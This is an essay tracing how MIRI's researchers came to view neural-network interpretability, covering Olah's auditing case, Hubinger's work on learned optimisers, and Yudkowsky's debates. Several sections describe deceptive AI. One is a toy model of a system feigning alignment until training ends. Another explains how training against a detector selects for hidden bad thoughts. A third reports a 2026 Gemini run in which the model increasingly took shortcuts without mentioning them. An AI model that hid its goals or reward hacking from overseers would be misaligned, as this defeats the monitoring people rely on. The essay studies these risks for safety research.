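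One commenter on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* thought the argument undermined itself. In the commenter's view, interpretability can succeed only if a network can be translated into something people understand, and if so, it makes sense to wish people had built that version directly. 1a3orn replied that being able to translate a system into another form doesn't mean anyone could have found it in that form.

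The first switch network, for example, is equivalent to a short rule for any dimmer settings: add the two settings, and if the total is more than 1, subtract it from 2. People can find this rule by checking when each unit switches on, because between those points the network is a simple formula. The same method works in principle for much larger networks of this type. But 300 units have up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so although an equivalent rule exists, nobody could write it out, let alone discover it from scratch.

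Another commenter answered that this rules out only crude methods. Programmers used to write rules by hand for evaluating chess positions, and the rules worked reasonably well and kept improving until neural networks replaced them. The commenter expected hand-built AI to be slower to develop than neural networks, but not hopelessly slow. They conceded that this prediction was mainly about a world in which people had given up neural networks, and that where both approaches exist, neural networks would produce AI first.

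That is a serious concession for a programme with a deadline, unless deep learning was going to stall. Yudkowsky seems to have expected it to stall. A commenter quotes him telling Lex Fridman in an interview that GPT-4 had gone further than he had thought this kind of system would, and that he had been wrong.

One commenter on 1a3orn's essay agreed that no inherently readable alternative would work, but objected that the structure of networks adds its own difficulties, such as packing several unrelated concepts into the same units. 1a3orn accepted that the essay had made interpretability sound too easy. Someone else proposed building AI out of several networks joined by narrow, deliberately designed connections, so that people could at least see what passes between them. 1a3orn supported this but doubted that anyone could take it very far.

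MIRI's best defence is that it never needed to make everything transparent. Soares was looking for transparent *parts* of cognition, and one of 1a3orn's critics suggested that the part of an agent that chooses actions is probably very simple compared with its model of the world. If people could build the simple part from components they understood, it might matter less that the world model was opaque. But anyone who connected a perfectly transparent decision-maker to an opaque model would still face Soares's diamond problem, and would have to find the things the goal refers to in that model.

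## 2019: a MIRI researcher sets out Chris Olah's case for interpretability

While some of its staff were looking for a replacement for gradient descent, MIRI hired Evan Hubinger, who was trying to make networks trained by gradient descent safe. Hubinger had spent the summer of 2019 as an intern at OpenAI under Paul Christiano and, according to his résumé, began his MIRI fellowship that November. On November 1, he posted *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), which explained why Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team, thought that studying trained networks could help make advanced AI safe.

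The post is evidence of what interested a new MIRI employee, but it doesn't represent either organisation's views. Hubinger calls it his own interpretation of Olah, and most of their conversations must have taken place before he joined MIRI. Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views, but that he wasn't speaking for the colleagues who had shaped them. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger says that joining MIRI didn't reflect any substantive change in his beliefs, and that MIRI had agreed to exempt his research from its policy of keeping results private.

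### Noodles and woks

By 2018 researchers could see that units in the middle of an image network responded to things like buttons, patches of cloth and buildings. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) acknowledges that these findings left out how the units affect what the network does. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), by researchers at OpenAI and Google, went further by mapping whole layers of InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories.

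The researchers took one random patch from each of a million photographs and recorded how strongly every unit in a layer responded to it. This produced a million lists of numbers, each with perhaps 512 entries. A program arranged the lists on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers laid a grid over the map, averaged the lists in each square, and searched for a picture that would produce the average. This resembles the activation maximisation Muehlhauser cited in 2013, but it shows combinations of units. One region of the map showed fur, eyes and noses, and another showed sand giving way to water.

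They also estimated how much each square pushes the network toward each category by multiplying the strength of each response by the rate at which it raises the category's score.

| | Effect on "fireboat" | Effect on "streetcar" |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Water | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 3 × −0.4 = −1.2 |
| Total | 2.8 | 0.4 |

These numbers are invented, but in the real network, too, windows alone counted more towards "streetcar" than towards "fireboat", and a background of water or buildings helped to tell the two apart.

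OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a more worrying discovery. The network distinguished woks from frying pans partly by shape, but also by whether there were noodles nearby. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture fooled it 45% of the time. Other changes that people designed after studying the network worked up to 93% of the time. The mistake is like the one in the tank story, but here the researchers found it by looking inside the network and then confirmed it with an experiment.

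"Understanding" a network in 2019 therefore meant knowing many of the concepts it represented and roughly how they influenced its answers, but not yet how the network computed those concepts. An atlas also shows only how the network reacts to the sampled photographs, so it could miss a dangerous reaction to something none of them contained.

### From auditing to design

Olah's main reason for doing this work was auditing. Before releasing a system, developers could inspect what it had learned and, if they found something dangerous, discard the system and train another. His team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher tampers with a network, for example by making it classify any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. Another has to work out what changed by looking inside the network, without seeing any of its mistakes. Hubinger adds that auditing could help a lot as long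 as the system isn't trying to deceive the tools.

The second benefit is deliberate design. Machine learning researchers mostly try things and keep whatever scores well. Olah hoped that better tools would let them learn why a network works and use that to design the next one. For example, his team had found that many image networks recognise dogs by detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and combining the results. Someone who knows this could build the arrangement on purpose and would know what each part was for. By doing this one part at a time, researchers could turn an opaque system into one they understood, without needing a theory of agents first.

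The post is the best early case for replacing agent theory with interpretability, although it never mentions agent theory and neither man claimed that interpretability could replace it. Soares had argued in 2015 that people need the right concepts before they can learn much from inspection, whereas Olah expected them to get those concepts by inspecting. He also expected partial understanding to raise people's standards. Someone who has only seen bridges made from piles of wood may see nothing wrong with a bigger pile, but someone who has seen engineers analyse a bridge's structure will notice when nobody has done so.

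The bridge analogy also supports Soares's position, because engineers analyse bridges with a theory of forces. People can tell whether a dog detector works because they already know what a dog is, but they would have no such check for the part of a network that compares plans.

Deliberate design also had a practical problem, which Olah described in the comments. His team had noticed that InceptionV1's detectors for three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggested adding units there. Meanwhile, someone else added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results. Olah took this as a reason not to worry much that interpretability would speed up AI, since it would have to improve a lot before it could compete with trial and error. But it also gave developers little reason to adopt his method. The commenter Raemon worried about a middle stage in which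 people understand enough to build general AI but not enough to align it.

The third item on Olah's list was feedback on how a network reaches its answers, much as teachers ask students to show their work. This could help the overseer in Taylor and colleagues' plagiarism example, who can't judge a novel from the finished text alone. But Olah and his co-authors had warned in 2018 that if people train a network to look right when they inspect it with their tools, it may learn to fool them.

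The last benefit was "microscope AI". Developers would train a network only to predict, read out what it had learned, and leave the decisions to people. Olah compared this to having access to everything Google Translate has implicitly learned about language, instead of asking it for translations. He thought microscopes probably couldn't compete with AI agents, and was counting mostly on the other benefits. Daniel Filan reviewed the post about a year later and suggested the game of Go as a test. Players had learned a lot from the moves and estimates of very strong Go programs, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from looking inside one.

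### What an inspector should look for

Hubinger's own research was partly about what people should look for inside a network. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues analyse trained systems that are themselves optimisers. MIRI supported the research, Hubinger began it as a MIRI intern, and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI was a co-author.

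"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans, for ones that score well on a goal represented inside the system. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because it keeps water in without searching for ways to do so. Since the definition concerns what happens inside a system, observing the system's behaviour isn't enough to tell whether it is an optimiser.

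They also offer a simple model of when training would produce an optimiser. Suppose training can supply P units of effort and the system will face N kinds of situation, each needing a different approach. Training can prepare the system for each kind, or it can spend f(x) units giving the system a search procedure that does x units of work on the spot. Each kind of situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

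units. Say P is 1,000, and a procedure that does 10 units of work costs 500. With 10 kinds of situation, preparation alone provides 100 units for each, while the search option provides 50 + 10 = 60. With 100 kinds, preparation provides only 10, and the search option provides 5 + 10 = 15. Varied tasks therefore favour learned optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications, but it does suggest which networks to inspect most carefully.

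A learned optimiser may have the wrong goal. If every door in a training maze is red, a system that seeks doors and one that seeks red things behave identically until the doors are painted blue. A more capable system could deliberately hide its wrong goal. Suppose its makers want it to go to corner A of a grid, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and if it goes to B in either of the first two runs, training will change its goal to A. It reaches B only once if it goes there immediately, but three times if it goes to A twice first, so its best plan is to do what its makers want until training ends.

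For this to happen, the system has to care about what happens after training changes it, know something about what training rewards, and expect the threat of being changed to go away. An inspector could look for each of these. But Hubinger and colleagues say it would be hard to tell whether a network is an optimiser at all, because networks are hard to interpret and nobody has a general, precise definition of "optimiser".

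### Training against the worst case

During his OpenAI internship, Hubinger developed one of Christiano's ideas into a training proposal, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The training is meant to stop a system from ever behaving "unacceptably", which includes deceiving people but not making honest mistakes.

Hubinger first considers how reassuring good behaviour in training should be. If people start with no idea how often a system misbehaves, and it then behaves acceptably N times, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in the next M is M / (N + M + 1). After a million good results, that is about 1% for the next 10,000 and 50% for the next million. This calculation assumes that training and use are alike, but a deceptive system would look for differences between them, such as the date.

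An adversary trained to find inputs that make the system misbehave would fail in Shlegeris's example, because it couldn't find the factors of the 617-digit number. Christiano's solution is to let the adversary describe the input instead of producing it, as "one that contains the factors". An overseer, such as a person who can consult the system itself, then estimates how likely such an input is to occur and how likely the system is to misbehave if it does. If the estimates are 1% and 50%, the combined risk is 0.5%, and training penalises the system accordingly.

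The overseer can't try the system on an input that nobody can produce, so this depends on looking inside. Hubinger lists what the overseer's tools might need to reveal:

- what the system knows about the world, including what it doesn't say
- which factors affect its decisions most
- what it would do in situations that nobody can set up
- what goal it is pursuing, if it searches among plans

He suggested designing the system with separate parts for its model of the world, its search procedure and its goal, then using interpretability to check that the parts have stayed separate. The overseer could then check whether the goal is aligned, and would only need to check that the other two parts don't favour any particular goal. This combines interpretability with transparency by design. Hubinger thought the approach had little chance of working without a good enough transparency method.

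Nobody would arrive at this list just by browsing an activation atlas. InceptionV1's atlas shows fur and noodles, but not what a goal would look like. The theory of learned optimisers is much less formal than *Logical Induction* and is about trained systems instead of ideal reasoners, but it serves the purpose Soares had wanted theory to serve.

### Scale and resistance

According to Hubinger, Olah differed from many people in AI safety mainly because he believed very strong interpretability was possible. He imagined translating a network into human-readable code, perhaps as much as in the kernel of the Linux operating system. He thought this would take an enormous amount of work, but that people could do it if they were willing to inspect every unit.

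Olah didn't expect networks to get steadily harder to interpret as they improved. Very simple models are easy to understand. He thought somewhat larger ones are confusing because they can't represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. Better networks have clearer concepts, and he found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until AI reached roughly human level, after which its concepts would still be clear but increasingly alien.

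Wei Dai asked whether anyone had translated even a 100-unit network into a readable form. Gabriel Goh, from Olah's team, replied that they were working through "a fairly sophisticated vision model" and making progress. His standard was that the readable version should replace the original without any loss of accuracy. Filan was still unconvinced in his later review. By then the team had published detailed findings about the insides of networks, but it had inspected units and connections by hand, and Filan didn't expect that to scale. He also pointed out that people's concepts are easy for other people to understand, yet neuroscientists struggle to find them in the wiring of a brain.

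Olah accepted that the work might stop making progress on systems that are larger, use language or make plans. But he said that many people in 2013 had thought that really understanding vision networks was impossible, and he worried that critics were moving the goalposts. His first three years had involved many dead ends, and he admitted that he was probably motivated more by the beauty of the partial answers than by optimism. The unexpected progress on vision networks is a fair reason to keep trying, but it isn't much evidence about whether the work will succeed on a network that plans.

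Olah's replies don't address a system that resists inspection. Ben Pace raised a related problem, that software is very hard to secure if nobody built security in from the start. He asked how dangerous optimisation gets into a system, and what would make it possible to find and remove it. Hubinger's training proposal offers a partial answer. If the overseer checks often enough to catch a system before it learns to deceive, it doesn't have to see through every possible deceiver. When a check finds a problem, the developers go back to just before it appeared and retrain from there. This works only if the warning signs are visible early, which nobody had shown.

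### How MIRI responded

Olah and Hubinger agreed with MIRI that it was dangerous to rely on powerful systems that nobody understood. They were far more hopeful than Soares had been in 2018 about making trained networks understandable, although Hubinger did not promise that the tools would arrive in time. Deliberate design suggests that such understanding might be enough without prior theory, but Hubinger's own proposal used theory to specify what people had to find.

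MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* quotes an unnamed MIRI researcher who found Olah's take on transparency "good to see" and thought microscope AI seemed a useful concept. The newsletter includes a warning not to treat such remarks as anything like a consensus. Still, at least one person at MIRI was praising Olah's ideas well before Yudkowsky did so publicly.

In its fundraising post that month, MIRI (2019) restated its old position that humanity lacked some of the core concepts needed to align advanced AI. It also reported that Garrabrant and other MIRI researchers found Hubinger's work "quite exciting", and that Garrabrant considered the paper on learned optimisers about as important as *Embedded Agency* for explaining the difficulties of alignment.

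Olah wanted many more people to study neural networks. He hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, and had founded a journal, *Distill*, partly so that researchers could build careers on interpretability. MIRI was asking donors for $1 million to help expand its own research team, and in its fundraising post it didn't recommend supporting interpretability work elsewhere.

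## 2021–2023: praise for interpretability, with reasons it would not be enough

By September 2021 Yudkowsky was praising Olah by name. In the online chat that MIRI released as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said he felt "very grim" about the AI safety community. He expected Olah to get "far too little done far too late". He thought that when a dangerous system arrived, researchers would be able to point to an interesting pattern in layer 47, but not to tell whether the system was plotting to kill them. Still, he considered Olah exceptional for trying to do work on a path to "anything important at all".

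Yudkowsky's compliment to Olah is significant because he praised few other researchers. He credited Christiano with trying to have foundational ideas (all of them wrong, in his view) and Stuart Armstrong with good work on how to make an AI accept being shut down. He also credited a few people who had worked at MIRI, including Taylor. Most other work in the field seemed to him fake, pointless or predictable. His complaint about Olah's research was that it would come too late. He didn't say that deciphering networks was impossible or a waste of effort.

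### When the praise began

This seems to be the earliest dated praise of interpretability from Yudkowsky or Soares, since the praise in MIRI's December 2019 newsletter came from an unnamed researcher. But almost three months after the chat, when MIRI (2021) announced a new project on language models, Soares wrote that "we have said for years" that "Circuits-style" research deserves all the money it can use productively. The first article in Circuits, a series in which Olah's team traced how the units of image networks work together, came out in March 2020. Soares was therefore either calling less than two years "years" or including praise for Olah's earlier work.

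He didn't name any of the earlier statements. He and Yudkowsky may well have made them in conversation, but MIRI's 2018 strategy post and 2019 fundraising post contain no such statements.

In the September chat, Yudkowsky said that more money for alignment didn't obviously help, because it just produced more low-quality work. This is consistent with the remark that used the word "productively" if interpretability was one of the few things worth funding and could use only a limited amount of money.

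Soares was announcing a less ambitious kind of interpretability project. Language models could already run text adventures, in which a player types actions and the model describes what happens. MIRI offered $1.2 million for examples of such stories, each about 300,000 words long, with the author's thoughts written out at every step. It hoped to train a model to write similar thoughts before each passage. In the sample story, a student at a magical academy hears a shout. The thoughts record that the shout came from a fire mage who has just seen a zombie, which the player doesn't know yet. An operator could test whether the model uses that thought by changing the zombie to a dropped tray and seeing whether the story changes.

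Soares admitted that he didn't have much hope for alignment plans that rely on AI having thoughts people can read, and he gave work by Olah, Christiano and Hubinger as examples. In the same post, he said that Olah's kind of research deserved all the money it could use, so he evidently didn't think it had to be sufficient, or even likely to succeed, to deserve support. He and Yudkowsky wanted to run a project to test how far a modern system's thinking could pass through readable steps. They had already tried the project privately that year and found it too slow. MIRI shut it down in May 2024.

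### What a proof about a network would prove

Yudkowsky's longest argument about opaque networks in the September chat was with Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who took part under his own name. Omohundro was much more optimistic because he thought people could constrain AI with mathematical proof. Proofs can be quick to check even when they are hard to find. A 500-line program can quickly check all 38,000 theorems in MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics, and an early language-model prover could already prove 56% of them. Omohundro wanted hardware that would run an AI program only after checking a proof that the program stays within safe limits. The limits would be very strict at first, and people would relax them as they learned more.

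Yudkowsky didn't see how to prove anything relevant about a system made of enormous lists of numbers. "What kind of theorem?" he asked. "What the heck would it say?"

The two switch networks show what he meant. It is easy to prove that each network's output stays between 0 and 1, whatever the settings of the two dimmers. Yet the networks disagree when both dimmers are halfway, so the theorem doesn't help decide which one does what its makers wanted. The theorem is about two numbers, *a* and *b*, and would still be true if the network were connected to something other than dimmers.

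Omohundro pointed out that interval arithmetic, Soares's example from 2018, can put guaranteed bounds on a network's calculations. Yudkowsky answered that the floating-point rounding errors these bounds control were never going to kill anyone. An anonymous participant agreed that existing proofs about such computations were much too low-level and had no bearing on what the computations mean.

Omohundro also expected people to abandon the wasteful networks of the time fairly soon for something more precise, and he recommended a way of representing probabilities that looked easier to interpret. Yudkowsky replied that Omohundro was "preaching to the choir", but he thought that even a tidy representation learned by a machine would come "uncommented", like a program without the programmer's notes.

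Suppose a system stores its beliefs as a table of probabilities and its goal separately. Anyone can read that variable 4,017 is true with 83% probability and that the system's goal is to maximize variable 212. Someone might prove that it always picks the action with the highest expected value of variable 212. But nobody wrote down what variable 212 stands for, and it may not match any human concept, or exactly match anything in the world. This is Soares's diamond problem again, and it is close to Muehlhauser's 2013 point about Bayesian networks with hundreds of meaningless nodes. Yudkowsky called the distance between what people can prove and what they want to be true a "type-gap". He allowed that it might be possible to cross, but said it could not be dismissed.

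Omohundro's proposal is stronger when the theorem is about behaviour. His example was a robot butler that must not leave the house. Engineers can formally describe the robot, the house and the control program, and a proof that the motors stop at the door doesn't depend on the robot's goals. But the robot could still telephone someone outside. Omohundro admitted he wasn't sure how to constrain language, but he thought many socially important uses of AI wouldn't need a system with nearly that much freedom. Yudkowsky thought restricted systems would be too weak to stop somebody else from building an unrestricted one a year or two later. So they disagreed partly about mathematics and partly about whether safe, limited AI would be enough.

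### Is this the old argument?

Much of Yudkowsky's argument repeats MIRI's earlier one. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein wanted people to state precisely what problem a system is supposed to solve before trusting any particular system to solve it. Yudkowsky's question about what the theorem would say has the same purpose. A complete and correct account of a network's arithmetic won't supply that specification, so he still thought interpretability would not be enough.

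By 2021 Yudkowsky was less optimistic about what theory could offer. The old argument was that if people worked out the theory in time, they could justify confidence in a system designed around it. That year he told Omohundro that even if programmers built a system's goal from parts they understood, the claim that the goal means what people want would depend on "much shakier reasoning." He also said that such a system would require a complete change in how people do machine learning. MIRI had publicly set out to find an alternative to gradient descent three years earlier. When someone asked how he would reassign researchers if he could, his first thought was "I don't know," and he didn't propose moving them into agent theory.

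Yudkowsky also rejected the suggestion that partial understanding would be enough. A participant proposed that people could check an AI's explanations and proofs, with help from weaker AI, without producing the designs themselves. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could use the explanations to manipulate its readers, so people would need grounds to trust it before they looked. The participant answered that the plan was to speed up ordinary engineering by automating tasks that people know how to check, not to start with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought this would take about fifty years too long.

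### Detecting a bad plan and building a good system

In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) turned these arguments into a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. MIRI later put an edited edition, *AGI Ruin*, on its website. That edition is somewhat better evidence of MIRI's position than the chat, although Yudkowsky still writes in the first person.

Yudkowsky denies that any of the problems are impossible in principle. He thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of what the book might contain is the "max(0, …)" in the switch networks. This function is very simple and works much better than the fragile ones most networks used before it, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it. The delay was tolerable because a badly chosen function only made their networks train poorly, whereas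 he expects the first serious mistake with a powerful enough AI to kill everyone.

The points on interpretability continue the argument from the chat. Yudkowsky says that nobody knows what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", and that graphs of a network's attention don't show whether it is planning to kill people. He then supposes that the tools do work, and that researchers discover such a plan in a system still too weak to carry it out. One company might refuse to run the system, he argues, but another would destroy the world two years later. Knowing that a medium-strength system plans to kill people doesn't enable anyone to build a stronger system without such a plan.

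In a small enough network, finding the fault shows how to fix it. The bank's mortgage network treats people from poor districts worse because its second unit is max(0, *j* + *s* − 2*p*). An auditor who finds the −2 can change it to 0, and the network then approves anyone with a job or savings, wherever they used to live. This works because a single number causes the whole fault and everyone knows what it should be. Yudkowsky claims that nobody knows of any such number for a goal. Earlier in his list, he says there is no general way to put a chosen inner property into a trained system or to verify that it is there.

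Even finding a unit that responds to lies might not show that a system is lying. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, distinguished between a system that knows about lies, one that can lie, and one that is lying. Such a unit could appear in all three.

Yudkowsky's argument that a warning would be useless also depends on the other companies carrying on. In 2021 he doubted that public fear of AI could bring more than a short delay. But since 2023 MIRI has been trying to persuade governments to stop everyone at once, and clear evidence that a real system was planning to kill people would surely help. Interpretability is therefore more valuable under MIRI's present strategy than under the one Yudkowsky had in mind in 2022, though this does not affect the technical point.

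Charbel-Raphaël complained that interpretability encourages people to build dangerous AI first and align it afterwards, when they should aim for AI that is safe by design. A commenter on the post replied that understanding what happens inside neural networks is how people will get safety by design, and that the uses of a scientific breakthrough are very hard to foresee. Olah also hopes that understanding networks will lead to safe design. If they are right, interpretability could eventually supply the missing design principles, and the gap Yudkowsky sees between warning of danger and designing a safe system would be temporary. He would presumably answer that the principles won't arrive in time.

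Some of Yudkowsky's other points would apply even if people could read everything inside a network. A powerful AI considers options that people wouldn't think of, and its actions work through parts of the world that people don't understand. He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not know why cold air comes out, because they lack the physics. He also expects the contents of a powerful network to be so alien that they might not translate into human terms, whereas Olah expected this only of systems beyond roughly human level.

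### Training against a detector

The obvious way to turn a detector into a safe system is to penalise the network during training whenever the detector finds a bad thought. Yudkowsky next argues that this training selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Olah and his co-authors had given a similar warning in 2018.

Suppose a team has 10,000 candidate systems, of which 6,000 are fine, 3,800 are plainly bad and 200 are subtly bad. Its detector catches 90% of the plainly bad systems and 10% of the subtly bad ones, and never flags a fine one. The team discards the systems it catches, then checks the rest again.

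| Rounds of checking | Fine | Plainly bad | Bad but hard to see | Share of all systems that are bad | Share of bad systems the next check would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 3,800 | 200 | 40% | 86% |
| 1 | 6,000 | 380 | 180 | 9% | 64% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 38 | 162 | 3% | 25% |

The team is much better off than when it started, but its detector has become much less useful. Gradient descent would make this worse because it adjusts a system in whatever direction lowers the penalty, rather than just choosing among existing systems. It can therefore produce new disguises.

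Four years later Google tested this by accident. Present-day language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, somewhat as MIRI had wanted in its text adventures. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well on a task without really doing it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't feed into any released model. During training, words to do with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the answers that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

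If the 26% fairly measures the increase in shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The shortcuts it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to about 80. Anyone who judged the model by the words it used would have thought it was improving when it was getting worse.

In a similar run where the penalty couldn't act on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, but no evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, which might have come from the rest of the training. Yudkowsky's point implies some real improvement along with the concealment, and these figures show no sign of any.

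This supports the concealment half of his point, but only for written reasoning. A model can leave a word out of its written reasoning and still do the same calculation, because the words are only part of what happens inside it. To escape a tool that reads its internal activity, it would have to do the calculation in a form the tool doesn't recognise. That may be harder, but Google's run can't show how much harder. Google cited the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same policy makes sense for internal tools, because a team that uses a detector only for checking, not for training, can trust it for longer. But the team then needs another way to fix the problems it detects.

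### Should the research be public?

In April 2023 Soares gave interpretability his warmest public support so far. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he said that he had long supported the research publicly and still did. He thought it was among the best work that many people could do in small steps to improve humanity's chances. He was describing work suited to a large field, whereas in 2014 he and Fallenstein had picked problems for a very small institute, partly because hardly anyone else was working on them. He didn't say that interpretability should replace agent theory, or that it would be enough.

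The post was meant to warn researchers that if they succeeded in understanding how neural networks work, they might also learn how to make them more capable. Soares wanted researchers to keep any such discoveries private. He suggested that a group of people at different organisations share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance AI. MIRI had applied a much stricter version of this policy to its own research since 2018.

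He acknowledged that secrecy slows research. He guessed that the field was not yet close to discoveries that would make AI much more capable, and that it needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But he also expected that if interpretability became good enough to make a real difference, it would seriously advance AI capabilities before it saved anyone. He had no good solution and left researchers to weigh the downsides themselves. He made clear that people who openly work on making AI more capable were the bigger problem.

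One commenter thought Soares was picturing interpretability as a series of insights, when much of it consists of tools. Early cars and guns became good through thousands of small changes by their users, and so did the free software that researchers use to build neural networks. The commenter preferred a world in which AI advances six months sooner but everyone can easily look inside their models. This argument about tools is strong, but it doesn't obviously conflict with Soares's proposal. A team could release a tool and keep a particular discovery to itself, though this becomes difficult when the tool makes the discovery easy.

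Whether interpretability speeds up AI is partly an empirical question. Another commenter knew of only two papers that had used it to improve language models, both from the same laboratory, and thought most progress came from trying changes and keeping the ones that work. Olah had seen the same with InceptionV1. But the commenter had also heard the argument that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, so developers might turn to interpretability for ideas. Charbel-Raphaël argued in 2023 that the world wasn't coordinated enough for public interpretability research, but later decided this was generally wrong because the research hadn't made AI much more capable. Charbel-Raphaël still wouldn't have been very surprised if it led to a completely new and more efficient way of building AI.

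## The 2025 claim of long-standing support, and what interpretability has delivered

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers about why they expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. In an answer in its online supplement, *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* (2025), they call themselves fans of interpretability. They write that "a decade ago" they told a major philanthropic foundation that if it could work out how to spend a billion dollars on interpretability research, it absolutely should. The foundation didn't spend the money, and they say they would give the same advice today.

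### A billion dollars for interpretability

Yudkowsky and Soares don't name the foundation. Open Philanthropy is an obvious candidate, since it studied MIRI closely in 2016, but they could mean another one. A billion dollars is two thousand times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI after that review.

They cite no document from the time, and Soares doesn't mention the advice in his best-known public statements from those years. In his 2016 reply to Open Philanthropy's reviewers, for example, he didn't ask anyone to fund interpretability. This is weak evidence against the claim, because people often advise funders in private, and the reply, a defence of agent theory, was an unlikely place to recommend a different field. The claim is more believable because Muehlhauser advised investing in transparency in 2013, and Soares said in 2021 that he and others had wanted work like Olah's funded for years.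 But neither mentioned a foundation or a billion dollars there, so for now the claim depends on memory.

Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons are mostly about what a foundation can do well. They thought outsiders could expand interpretability research much more easily than they could expand MIRI's own work. Established researchers could move into it if someone paid them enough, and a grantmaker could more easily tell whether the results were any good. In a note, they add that the foundation wouldn't have had to solve the problem of "giving money to weirdos", meaning unusual people whose credentials don't show their ability. They believe when a bureaucracy tries to fund such people, the money goes to applicants who seem just unusual enough to make the officials feel brave.

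Someone with these reasons could believe that theory mattered more and still send the billion dollars to interpretability, because a handful of theorists can't use that much money. If the account is accurate, Yudkowsky and Soares wanted funders to support interpretability years before Olah's team traced how the units of an image network work together. They would also have wanted this while Soares was publicly arguing for agent theory. Yudkowsky's praise in 2021 would then not mean he had changed his mind about funding. We couldn't infer from the advice whether they expected the research to succeed. In 2018 Soares thought that AI built on the principles of the time would be too opaque to align, so he may have thought interpretability was worth a billion dollars even though it was unlikely to succeed.

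They guess that in early 2025 interpretability still had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much money as work on making AI more capable.

### Deep Blue as the standard

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" to the question of whether experts understand AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Yudkowsky and Soares quote a reply from Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm later admitted that the claim was false.

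Interpretability researchers mostly study a network's activations, the numbers it produces while handling an input, rather than the numbers that training sets. In the first switch network, the activations with both switches on include 1.6 and 2.5. Researchers can often link an activation to a concept, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to a biochemist's belief that some protein may be involved in Parkinson's disease. The engineers of Deep Blue knew far more about their program. They could have said everything that each number in it meant, and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed a number.

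Yudkowsky and Soares write that, by that standard, all the work on interpretability hasn't gone a thousandth of the way, though they admit they didn't calculate the figure. They also guess that the field is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be "to tackle the big problems in AI". Nobody has a unit for understanding, but if it doubled every year, a fifty-fold improvement would take between five and six years, and a 5,000-fold one a little over twelve. They are more pessimistic because each generation of AI is much more complex than the last, and they find it hard to see interpretability ever catching up at the current pace.

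The two guesses measure different things. If the field is less than a thousandth of the way to the Deep Blue standard, fifty times as much understanding would still be less than a twentieth of what that standard requires. So at the hopeful end of their range, people could tackle the big problems without knowing what every number means. At the other end, 5,000 times as much could be more than a complete Deep Blue-style account, which would make sense if knowing the meaning of every number weren't enough to tackle those problems.

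Yudkowsky and Soares do think something else is missing, because what people understand so far is at the wrong level of abstraction. Their example is a car's differential, which lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds in a bend. An explanation in terms of quantum fields would be true, but to understand how the differential works, someone needs to know about the gears. Similarly, a person could know everything about a network's numbers and how training set them, and still be baffled by what the system does. They call the missing subject "AI psychology" and consider it even less developed than human psychology. In 2015 Soares looked to mathematical theory for the missing concepts. "AI psychology" sounds more like a subject people would learn by studying real systems, though Yudkowsky and Soares don't say whether theory would contribute to it.

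### Why 9.11 seemed bigger than 9.9

The finding they praise most came from Transluce, an independent research lab run by people they know. In 2024 people online noticed that language models gave 9.11 as bigger than 9.9, and produced arguments for that answer when asked to explain it. Transluce investigated this in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model.

Its researchers had recorded which words and sentences most strongly activated each position in the model, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. They asked the model which number was bigger, got the wrong answer, and looked up the positions that were most active, especially on the word "bigger". According to the summaries, some responded to the September 11 attacks, dates in general, or Bible verses. September 11 comes after September 9, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. When the researchers suppressed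 the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that decimal arithmetic pushes the model toward 9.9 with a strength of 2, while dates and Bible verses push it toward 9.11 with strengths of 1.5 and 1. The combined push favours 9.11 by 0.5. Without the dates and verses, it favours 9.9 by 2.

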